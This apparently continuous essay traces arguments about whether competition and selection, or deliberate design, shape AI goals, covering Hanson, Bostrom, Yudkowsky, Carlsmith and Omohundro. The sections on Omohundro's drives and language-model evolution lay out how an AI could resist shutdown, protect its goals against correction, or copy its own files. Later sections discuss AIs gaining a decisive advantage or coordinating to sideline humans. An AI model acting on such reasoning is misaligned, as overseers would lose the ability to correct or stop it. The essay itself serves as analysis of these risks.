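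In 2014 Bostrom describes the mindless outsourcers again with few changes, now calling their world "a Disneyland without children". He repeats his doubts about progress and costly display, and adds that young animals play mainly to learn skills, so a mind copied as a trained adult might not need to play. He changes his treatment of the singleton more. In 2004 he presented it as the remedy for competition, but in 2014 he also discusses how a multipolar world might become a singleton anyway, for example if a second technological leap gave one power a decisive lead.

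### What it costs to value something else

How much eudaimonic agents lose depends on how much they spend on play, love and art. If the two groups from the invented country start equal and there is no tax, the group that spends a hundredth of its gains on play, and so grows by 9.9% a year, has about 29% of the total after 1,000 years and about 0.01% after 10,000. If it spent half its gains on play, its share would fall below 1% within a century.

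But wealth can't grow by 10% a year for 10,000 years. At that rate, it would increase 10²²-fold in about 530 years, and there are only roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe. The playful group would still have 38% at that point. Growth may therefore end before a small disadvantage becomes decisive.

The playful group could also postpone its play. Its spending on play over 1,000 years totals only about 1% of its final wealth, but because it spends so early, it ends up with 40% of what it would have had by reinvesting everything. If it reinvests for the whole period and plays afterwards, it has half of the total wealth and has lost almost nothing except time. *Superintelligence* describes similar agents, clans of misers who start to spend only when there is nothing left to invest in.

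In 2012, Shulman applied this idea to Hanson's race for the stars. He imagined two civilisations near each other in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes. The Eudaimonians' probes behave almost exactly like the Locusts' until they get to the farthest galaxies they can reach, and only then start to create good lives.

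The only extra thing these probes have to carry is the instruction to do so. A probe already needs an enormous store of data to navigate and build copies of itself, and Shulman estimated that the instruction might add a billionth to it. Since data would be a small part of a probe's mass, this might slow the journey by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a smaller setback than an occasional meteorite would cause.

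In an infinite universe, even a trillionth would eventually be decisive. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies more than some billions of light-years away are receding too fast for any probe to reach, so the race has an end. The Eudaimonians would get about half of everything, and they could stop using up resources for speed once there was little left to claim. One reader replied that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient human.

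If this is right, Hanson's model shows only that colonists who care about something else will lose if they are impatient. Waiting works less well when the competition has no end, as in a permanent arms race. Bostrom's essay mentions eudaimonic agents who survive only by suppressing their inclinations forever, which leaves them no better off than if they had never had any.

### Strategy-stealing

The AI researcher Paul Christiano turned this into a more general assumption in 2019. He called it "strategy-stealing", after a proof in game theory about games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. Christiano suggested that competition for influence over the future is similarly close to symmetrical. People can have their own AIs copy whatever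 an AI with alien goals and equal resources does to gain influence, and decide later how to use it. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99%.

Christiano listed ways the assumption could fail, and a forum comment, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, sorts them into groups. In several, some goals are easier to pursue than others. For example, it is easier to build an AI or an institution that pursues a goal people can easily check, such as profit, than one that pursues a good childhood. Many people can also coordinate more easily around a simple goal. Some values require living humans who can work out what they want, which gives their rivals something to attack. Agents can also gain by threatening to destroy what others value, which the symmetrical picture leaves out.

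Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the assumption to separate several problems that people tend to treat as one. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) first distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When a parent hires a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. He thinks that human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive, but that human values might still compete if AIs work on their behalf.

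This distinction weakens the scenario of the mindless outsourcers. Ems can hire unconscious modules to do all their work and still decide, as owners, what the work is for. The danger is greatest if they also hand over those decisions, or if the modules pursue something slightly different from what their owners want.

Carlsmith also separates two disadvantages of having good values. One is the difficulty of building an AI that pursues them at all, which technical alignment research tries to reduce. The other comes from the values themselves, such as a rule against lying, and would remain even if alignment took no effort. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, noted the same split in a shorter version of the talk.

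### Races, theft and drifting values

Some competition leaves everyone worse off. In a simple model of a race, two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, empty one, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. Each does best by spending half of what it owns. They then split the new galaxy equally, which they could have agreed to do without spending anything, and have used up half of the old one. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about problems like this because both sides want a deal and better technology may make promises more credible.

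He is less hopeful about agents that want growth for its own sake, which he calls "locusts", a borrowed term. In the same model, a locust spends its whole half-galaxy on the race because it has no other use for it, and it won't agree to stop. The best reply is to spend about 41% of one's own half, which wins only 29% of the new galaxy. Strategy-stealing fails here because matching the locust's spending would win half of the new galaxy but use up everything one had, which is worse overall.

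It is hard to say how much this matters in space, because Hanson's papers on the frontier don't estimate what fraction of resources the race would consume. Near the speed of light, extra energy adds little speed. A probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about three and a half times as much energy as one travelling at 99%, but reaches a star 1,000 light-years away only nine years sooner. A colonist could still put more resources into extra probes or warships.

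If defending a star system takes fewer resources than attacking it, eudaimonic agents can safely settle down once they have claimed a place, without fear of theft. A commenter on Carlsmith's transcript thought this about 80% likely, since attackers would have to come a long way, and concluded that ignoring locusts might lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter also saw around a 40% chance that agents could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached. That ability would let someone with few resources do unlimited damage. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are that defenders would win in space.

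Values might also drift. If one in a thousand eudaimonic agents lost interest in play in each generation and none regained it, only 37% would still be interested after 1,000 generations, even if eudaimonic agents grew as fast as the others. Shulman answered that error-correcting codes make mutation far rarer in software than in animals. Bostrom accepts this for copying but not for learning and self-improvement. He suggests that an em might appoint a copy of itself to undo any changes the original wouldn't have approved of.

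The worry about drift is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's own solution. To explain how a singleton could govern distant colonies for millions of years, he supposes that it would give every colonist a lasting desire to obey its basic laws. If that is possible, eudaimonic agents could give their descendants a lasting desire for worthwhile lives. A singleton would still have one advantage, because it could postpone colonisation until the technology for this was ready, whereas competitors might have to launch before they were sure it worked. Carlsmith adds that agents who don't care what their descendants value needn't spend resources on making those values last.

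He lists other possible handicaps, including the need to protect fragile human bodies and a habit of thinking before acting. But he admits that he can easily find a competitor with an advantage because he gets to choose from all possible value systems, and that real competition may never produce locusts. He still worries because agents that come to value power for its own sake may gain more of it, which creates pressure in the direction of locusts. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over such competition, and he finds that control frightening.

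Carlsmith is also less sure than Bostrom that the winners' world would be empty of value. Locusts would need to be highly intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and outwit each other. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious. He thinks it is harder to argue that they would feel pleasure. He responds to the idea that whatever works well is beautiful by pointing out that missiles aren't that beautiful.

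## The case that AI goals are designed and not evolved

Hanson's ems and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers descend from people, so competition in their models acts on motives that evolution has already shaped. An AI that programmers write from scratch has no such ancestry. While Bostrom's essay was still circulating as a draft, Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that an AI's goals come from its designers, and later from its own changes to itself, so human evolution is a poor guide to them.

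"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however capable it becomes. He published the nearly book-length text through the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Selfishness as an evolved trait

Yudkowsky uses "selfishness" to mean any set of goals centred on whoever has them, not just greed. Natural selection acts mainly on individual organisms, so an animal's instincts serve that animal and, at most, its relatives and allies. A programmer doesn't need to give an AI goals centred on itself. To illustrate, Yudkowsky imagines someone pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning around to see what is behind it.

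Yudkowsky concludes that selfishness is added to a mind, and that an AI will lack it unless something puts it there. He rejects the objection that any mind must value itself because its goals are part of it. Such a mind, he argues, would value its goal system, the part that does the valuing. People value the whole person instead, and the whole person is what reproduces, so selection explains human selfishness better.

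An AI might also find retaliation useful, but it would keep it as a means and not turn it into a goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that manages traffic learns that retaliating sometimes stops people from interfering. It could work this out afresh each time, or give itself an instinct that reacts perhaps 1% faster. The AI would judge that change by its present goals, and would reject it because the instinct would also make it retaliate when that made the traffic worse.

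Some people objected to Yudkowsky's view on selection grounds, expecting a society of selfish AIs to outcompete a society of Friendly ones, as capitalist countries had outperformed communist ones. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AIs could trade, compete or give more resources to the best thinkers whenever this served their shared goals. Selfish AIs would have fewer options, because they could use only arrangements that benefited each of them individually. His argument is close to Christiano's later strategy-stealing assumption and can fail in the same ways.

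Yudkowsky added that if Friendly AIs turned out to be less efficient, a responsible builder should accept the loss of efficiency. But a selection argument is about what happens when less responsible builders don't accept it.

As *The Selfish Machine* recounts, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AIs won't develop human-like drives for dominance, because AIs aren't products of natural selection. Language models make this harder to believe, because they learn from huge amounts of text by people, who did evolve, and can pick up selfish patterns of behaviour from it without any competition among AIs.

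### The chess tournament

Yudkowsky describes natural evolution as design with zero intelligence. A designer thinks of a change, tests it and keeps it if it works. Evolution makes random changes without foresight and can test only whole organisms, so it can't try ten livers in one body and keep the best.

Yudkowsky asked how an AI with 1,000 units of computing power should improve itself if each test takes 10. It could use 990 units to think up a single change, use 90 to think up each of ten changes, or test 100 random ones. If a random change has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is about one in 10,000. A single well-considered change with a 1% chance is a hundred times more likely to work. He expected near-random mutation to be useful only to very immature AIs, or for improving parts as small as a sorting routine.

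Yudkowsky argued that an AI bred by evolution need not want to survive and reproduce, as many people assumed it would. His counterexample is a tournament in which an AI is copied, the copies mutate at random, and the best chess players supply the next generation. A game puts pawns in danger but never the program's code or memory, so the AI would evolve an instinct to protect pawns but not itself.

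A desire to reproduce would not last either. An AI that wants to win so that it can reproduce makes the same moves as one that only wants to win, but it needs an extra step of reasoning. Mutation would eventually remove that step.

The example usefully corrects loose selection arguments by showing that selection favors only traits that affect copying. But its result depends on the rules of the tournament, where winning is the only way to leave copies. If a commercial AI could gain users by making itself hard to replace, self-protection would help it spread.

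Yudkowsky similarly argues that evolution can favour sincere but self-serving beliefs. When a tribe chooses a chief, a candidate who honestly overrates himself can promise more than a modest rival and is harder to catch than a liar. To breed the same bias into AIs, someone would have to give them a social life, politics with room for lies, and something like a face that reveals what they believe.

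Yudkowsky still thought evolved AI would be unsafe. Under random mutation, only the traits that the current test measures are preserved, so an AI that began the chess tournament Friendly would lose its Friendliness. Adding tests of Friendliness would help for a while. But he doubted any set of tests could cover as many situations as the real world, and thought blind evolution would eventually remove whatever the tests didn't check. He headed his conclusion "Evolution is Not Safe" and wrote that he could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe.

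Yudkowsky was less worried about Friendly AIs that reproduce by buying their own hardware, which is close to the economy that Hanson and Bostrom describe. He thought a community of them could "smash evolution flat", because they would want their descendants to be Friendly too. They could screen each mutation with a tenth of their capacity and then again with all of it. If the second check ever found a problem the first had missed, they would abandon the whole process.

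But the community would have to include nearly all the AIs that mattered, and Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt that it would. He argued that evolution was so popular among academics that projects using it might have ten times the money and hardware of the closest comparable projects.

Like the tournament, modern training strengthens whatever earns reward. That is how training spread the deference to wrong hints that Soubki and colleagues measured, although nobody had set out to teach it.

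### Seven conditions for cumulative selection

Six years later, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky responded to Perry Metzger's prediction that selection will continue as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He objected that this leaves out how strong the selection is.

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears, because it starts in a single carrier that may leave no offspring by bad luck. Its chance of spreading is roughly twice its advantage, so the mutation with a 3% advantage that needs 768 generations to spread has only about a 6% chance of doing so. That time matches a standard approximation, 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, where *s* is the advantage and *N* is the population size, here 100,000.

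Yudkowsky gives seven conditions that together let evolution build complex traits:

1. The entities replicate.
2. They differ substantially in their traits.
3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The link between traits and reproduction persists.
5. Descendants inherit traits accurately over many generations.
6. New members frequently make up a significant share of the breeding population.
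7. All this stays true for many rounds.

Corporations fail to meet the conditions for natural selection mainly because they don't pass on their traits reliably. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into a subsidiary when the company spins one off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can't accumulate for much longer than that. DNA, by contrast, has about one copying error per hundred million letters in each generation.

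Yudkowsky compares the way bankruptcy removes incompetent companies to the way short-lived stars drop out of the night sky. The stars that remain don't pass on their long lives, so nobody expects to find complex machinery inside stars that keeps them burning. He adds that people can design a business feature that takes a thousand bits of information to specify, while bankruptcy contributes only a few. If half of all companies fail in one round, that round supplies at most one bit about what works.

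Commenters on the essay replied that companies needn't reproduce for their methods to spread. George Weinberg pointed out that they can copy each other's successful ideas. Another reader answered that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control despite decades of advocacy. A third suggested, following Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, that business plans evolve and companies merely carry them out. Business plans are a better candidate than companies, but people copy them loosely, so they still have trouble meeting the fifth condition.

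Self-copying nanomachines could have near-perfect inheritance but might lack variation. Yudkowsky cites a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the machines' building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble them all. A mutant would then leave no working descendants.

Some assembly errors might still pass from machine to machine even though they aren't in the instructions. Yudkowsky imagines one that cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds. The faster copying would have little time to matter. Even if each machine needed only one atom, 266 doublings would use up the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. By then the faster line would have gained about two parts in a million.

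One commenter doubted that builders would accept encryption, because the machines would have to keep decrypting their instructions and couldn't adapt to new threats. Encryption can prevent evolution among the machines that have it, but competition might favour builders who leave it out.

Another objection came from Bostrom, the commenter who gave the example of a nanomachine whose breaker fails. He accepted that complex new structures might need all seven conditions, but pointed out that a harmful result might not. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds, a single mutant that never stops copying itself would have a trillion descendants in about 11 hours. He made the same point about Hanson's space colonists. His objection leaves Yudkowsky's conclusion about complex traits intact, but it means that a replicator that doesn't meet all seven conditions may still be dangerous.

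### Self-preservation without evolution

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, explains why AIs might resist their owners even without an evolved survival instinct. Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced AI some of the same intermediate aims. He called these aims "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them.

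*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk given in March 2008, uses the example of a chess robot. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. It can play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire resources. It would win fewer games if someone gave it a different goal, so it also has a reason to protect its present goal.

Suppose a robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but would have to give up the chance to win ten games to resist being shut down. If it cares only about the number of wins, resisting is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%, even if the robot doesn't fear death or value itself.

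Yudkowsky's chess tournament produces the opposite, because it breeds programs that react to positions on a board and never have to reason about their own hardware. Omohundro's robot understands that it runs on a machine that someone can switch off.

In 2001, Yudkowsky explained why an AI might protect its goals. Suppose an AI is certain that it has the right three goals, and its programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two of the three, so judged by its present goals, it should stop them. Yudkowsky proposed making the AI treat its goals as guesses about what it ought to pursue, so that it would see a correction as useful information.

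Omohundro did give competition a small role. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, and a rival could profit from this. Markets and evolution push agents to remove such inconsistencies, but only those that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that can rewrite itself could look for every weakness in advance, so it might become more consistent than evolution could make it, even without rivals.

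Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He contrasted AIs with intelligent aliens, who would probably care about food, injury and offspring because they had evolved. An AI might care about none of these, and might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

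An AI with designed goals could still have reasons to survive and gather resources. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself and change bodies, so preserving its goals may matter more to it than keeping any particular machine running. He also argues that an AI without rivals might seek unlimited resources. Even an AI meant to make just 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made them, if it had no better use for those resources.

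Bostrom offers three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want: from its designers' intentions, from a human mind it copies, or from what would be useful for almost any goal. The list, which he doesn't claim is complete, leaves out selection, the basis of his 2004 essay.

An argument for AI risk no longer needed rivals, inheritance or generations, since a single AI with a badly chosen goal was enough. The remedy also changed, because designing an AI to accept shutdown solves the problem Omohundro describes for that AI. Selection arguments raise the further problem that other people may build AIs that don't accept shutdown, and that those AIs may spread faster.

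Instrumental convergence also met strong resistance. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, but that adults in his audiences had stood up and screamed at him.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, makes a calmer objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. More computing power would make the program better at chess, but wouldn't lead it to think about its power supply. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but less reassuring about an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, because its available actions may include copying its own files or stopping the process meant to shut it down.

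The drives also have exceptions. An AI might want to use as few resources as possible. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* suggests that an AI might also destroy itself to make way for a more capable AI with the same goals. Bostrom adds that rivals complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. An agent that starts late may gain nothing by expanding, because others have already taken all the resources within reach. His argument is therefore clearest for an AI that has no equals.

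### How language models fare on the seven conditions

Yudkowsky's conditions fit whole language models better than the answers inside one model, because developers copy and modify models over successive versions. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats training one model as development and applies the concept of evolution only to whole models and their lineages.

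The first condition, replication, holds because people can copy a model file exactly and as often as they like. Models needn't do the copying themselves, just as viruses evolve while relying on the cells they infect to copy them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that small models can also reproduce themselves with heritable variation, but the one real large language model it tested, among the smallest available, couldn't pass on its full competence within the computing budget.

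Models also vary, which is the second condition. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found great diversity among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that heritable variation isn't naturally present in modern AI, because a model is a fixed object that doesn't generate variants. Both can be true, since a file doesn't change by itself but developers constantly alter their copies. Developers could also stop altering them, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* notes that a language model, unlike any organism, can have a mutation rate of zero.

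The third condition, unequal reproduction, also holds. Developers run huge numbers of copies of some models and base new models on them, but abandon others.

Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the trait. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* measures fitness by benchmark performance, and developers will probably keep preferring capable models. It is much less clear that resistance to shutdown would lead to more copies of a model. Any such advantage might reverse as soon as customers noticed the resistance.

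Inheritance, the fifth condition, is perfect between exact copies and fairly strong within families. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that related models resemble each other significantly. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry, but that family trees can be reconstructed from the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Inheritance is weaker when a company trains a new model from scratch. The new model may share the old one's data and methods, but it has none of its weights, so the old model's quirks can easily disappear.

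The sixth condition, frequent births, clearly holds. In 2024, Hugging Face hosted over a million models and was gaining thousands a day.

The seventh condition is the weakest, because language models haven't been around for long. At two generations a year, a mutation with Yudkowsky's 3% advantage would take 384 years to spread. If AIs designed their own successors and produced a new generation every day, the mutation would spread in about two years.

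Random mutation and selection are unlikely to have built an elaborate survival instinct in today's models. But training and engineering give language models complex abilities without random mutation. A model that can plan might resist shutdown for the reason Omohundro gave, even if none of its ancestors did. Bostrom's one-step selection could then spread the behaviour if it helped the model get copied, or if it came with another trait that did, such as greater persistence at work.

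## Why a fast takeoff made competition seem irrelevant

Even if designers can build AIs without evolved selfishness, competition among many AIs could still decide which of them spread. A fast takeoff seemed to remove this worry, because a project that got far enough ahead could stop all the others, leaving no population for selection to act on. In the Price equation, the covariance term, which measures selection, is always zero for a population of one because its only member never differs from the average.

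### The Sysop scenario

Yudkowsky described such a world in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, and called it the "Sysop Scenario", after the system operator of a computer network. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in "polises", computers that each hold trillions of minds. Yudkowsky thought Egan had not explained why the polises are at peace with each other, when a single aggressor could start a war.

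Suppose that every AI that surpasses humans gets its own polis to run. Most of these AIs are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually an aggressor emerges and takes over everyone who isn't protected by an existing superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor (an invented figure), the chance of at least one is about 10% among ten AIs, 63% among a hundred and over 99% among five hundred.

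But if defences were perfect, nobody could rescue the victims of a "hell polis", whose rulers create and torture trillions of minds. Yudkowsky therefore thought a Friendly AI would probably become a single operating system for the whole Solar System. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, they would get an error message.

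A Sysop could also stop people from copying themselves into poverty the way Hanson's ems do. In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the Solar System among the six billion people alive at the time. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give that citizen enough computing power or other resources to live on. This rule would work only if nobody could escape it.

The card argument starts with a population and ends with a singleton, as does Bostrom's essay three years later. Yudkowsky's later objections to evolution among corporations don't apply to the card argument, because it requires only one step of selection.

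But a Sysop could also turn out to be bad, and then nobody would be left to resist it, whereas a hundred good AIs might join forces against one aggressor. Yudkowsky was less worried about this because he thought power corrupts humans for evolutionary reasons that don't apply to minds in general. He also left the decision about whether to have a Sysop to the Friendly AI. If someone showed that the dangers weren't real, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, there would be no case for having one.

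Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about the projects that build AI. He expected that once computing power was abundant enough, careless methods such as directed evolution would work quickly, and a project that "cheated" on safety would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation, but not a hundred. Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the careful project therefore had to finish before anyone else threw together an AI that could improve itself. On this view, competition mattered only until the first AI took off.

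### How a lead grows

Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, one some time behind the other. The leader's advantage is then

**leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2 to the power of (lead ÷ doubling time)**

If capability doubles every year, a leader who is six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable.

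This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower could copy everything the leader knew a week ago, the leader would be only twice as capable, even with weekly doubling. Growth must also continue for long enough. If it stopped after ten doublings, the leader would never be more than 1,024 times as capable, and its rival would catch up six months after the leader stopped improving. To keep its lead, the leader would have to stop its rival within those six months.

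Whether a fast takeoff produces a single winner therefore depends largely on how easily improvements spread between projects, the main subject of a long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their debate in late 2008 on the blog they shared, *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some later material. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, self-driven jump in an AI's abilities. Both men thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that someone should work on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

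Hanson expected many developers to trade and copy improvements, so AI as a whole might advance very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. He pointed out that growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were shared more widely each time, which he thought was mainly because know-how leaked more easily.

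He also cited Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without gaining a dominant position.

Yudkowsky preferred two older precedents, the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Humans had left chimpanzees far behind with brains only four times as large. He argued that an AI could go further, because it could redesign its own thinking and use each improvement to find the next. He also expected AIs to be too different to exchange much knowledge. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many different designs and then settle on common standards, and that groups who share improvements usually beat those who work alone.

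Much of the disagreement about fast takeoff was over what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly "architecture", the basic design, which a few deep insights could transform, while Hanson thought it was mostly "content", the detailed knowledge that accumulates slowly from many sources. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. Hanson thought this was far too little for world domination, because getting there from insignificance would take growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude.

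Yudkowsky thought that figure was too high for a single week. He expected an AI to need some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it mastered nanotechnology. He said his argument would still work if the jump took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unprecedented.

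Neither side had much data. Three transitions are not many to base a trend on, and Yudkowsky had only two, both in the distant past. Arguing from chimpanzees also assumes that laggards can't copy the leader. Chimpanzees couldn't copy what made humans successful, so their fate shows what can happen in that situation, but not whether AI projects would be in it.

### What selection would favour if nobody took over

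Selection arguments did appear in the debate. In the post "Evolved Desires", Hanson wrote that the future would be either a singleton or competitive, and that in a competitive future we could use selection to predict what creatures would want. For example, he argued that selection favours lineages that are cautious about risks affecting all their members at once.

A lineage's size after many rounds is its starting size multiplied by its growth factor in each round. The logarithms of these factors add, so over many similar rounds the lineages with the highest average logarithm of growth do best. Suppose a gamble either triples a lineage or cuts it to a fifth, with equal odds. It multiplies the lineage by 1.6 on average, but a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.6, so ten wins and ten losses leave it at 0.6% of its original size. A lineage that grew by a steady 10% per round would be 6.7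 times its original size after the same 20 rounds.

Hanson was responding to Shulman, who had suggested that evolved competitors might fight for the whole Solar System. For a lineage that values resources in proportion to their amount, a 1% chance of winning everything is as good as a guaranteed 1% share. Hanson thought that lineages shaped by many earlier risks would be too cautious to take that gamble. Shulman replied that agents with foresight would recognise when a battle differed from earlier ones and adapt. Yudkowsky added that agents who cared only about final numbers would behave just as cautiously in repeated gambles, so selection couldn't favour one kind of preference over the other. These are good objections, because Hanson's mathematics supports caution in gambles that recur but doesn't show how an agent would act if it expected one battle to settle everything.

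Yudkowsky accepted much of Hanson's picture of competition. In "Singletons Rule OK", he called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent" and cited both of Hanson's papers on space colonists. He expected competing agents to waste vast resources on defence as well as on the race to expand. He still wanted a singleton if AIs couldn't improve fast enough to take over, and suggested that uploads could set up a shared operating system controlled by majority vote.

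Hanson worried that this way of talking was itself dangerous. If people see a technology as a winner-take-all fight, they may stop sharing it and start treating their rivals as enemies, because they expect their rivals to do the same. Yudkowsky agreed that such expectations could be self-fulfilling when sharing would keep any one party from pulling ahead. But he thought AI would probably give someone the option of taking over even if everyone shared.

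Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs kept pace with each other, they could together leave humans behind. He thought they would gain from cutting slow, unproductive humans out of their legal system and could easily coordinate to do so. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves, so they wouldn't want to endanger them. This disagreement doesn't depend on how fast a single AI can grow, so Hanson could have been right about takeoff and still wrong about what would happen to people.

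Yudkowsky and Hanson never reached agreement. In 2011 they debated again at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 audience members sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and far more were undecided.

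### Reinvestment and decisive strategic advantage

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make his side of the debate more precise by asking how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting each improvement. He illustrated this with *k*, the number that determines whether a nuclear chain reaction grows. If *k* is 0.5, one unit of improvement leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, and the total never exceeds two. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth continues at a manageable pace. Yudkowsky took this to be roughly Hanson's view, but he expected *k* to be well above 1 for AI.

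The delay between rounds matters too. Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. If none of the neutrons had been delayed, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories will grow more slowly than one that can rewrite its code or take over existing servers.

Yudkowsky accepted that fast growth doesn't have to produce a single winner. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year, compared with about 3% for Australia's, because China could import knowledge that others had produced. By contrast, chimpanzees kept falling further behind early humans because genes didn't pass between them.

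In Yudkowsky's most extreme local scenario, a project only seven days ahead uses its final burst of growth to shut down or restrict every rival, and becomes a singleton. In the global scenario, AIs sell each other their improvements, and those that are behind catch up. Yudkowsky still thought the local scenario more likely because he expected very high returns on reinvestment. For example, if a simple trick produced superintelligence within five seconds, a rival was unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, and whoever found it would gain more by keeping it secret than by selling it. But he had moved closer to Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, and he now thought a competitive world of AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

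Such a world would still be dangerous for people, because they couldn't install the improvements that AIs traded and would fall behind unless some AIs cared about them. Yudkowsky noted that if one AI in a million did, humans might get the benefit of a millionth of the universe. Someone who sees little extra value in more people or longer lives would consider that most of what matters.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a project as having a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). An AI could be far ahead in research without having such an advantage, for example if its rivals had nuclear weapons that it couldn't disable.

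A project might also have the advantage and not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2008, when he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give someone the option of becoming a singleton. He thought an AI that only wanted to maximise something like paperclips would take that option, because it would gain far more by controlling the whole universe than by trading.

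The winner would also have to stay united. If it split, its parts could compete, and selection might begin again inside the singleton. Yudkowsky mentioned the view that very large minds must split into quarrelling parts, but he considered it a projection of human selfishness onto AI.

### Did selection arguments disappear?

There is some evidence that selection arguments became marginal. Most of the 62 chapters in Hanson and Yudkowsky are about how fast AI could grow and how widely the gains would spread, with "Evolved Desires" the clearest exception. In 2012, Yudkowsky listed Metzger's view that there will always be evolution as one of the favourite analogies that people cling to even after being shown mathematically how little evolution resembles design by an intelligence. Bostrom left selection off his list of ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. Hanson said in 2011 that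 he feared other scenarios were being neglected because takeover by one AI "looks so sexy", although those scenarios included his own.

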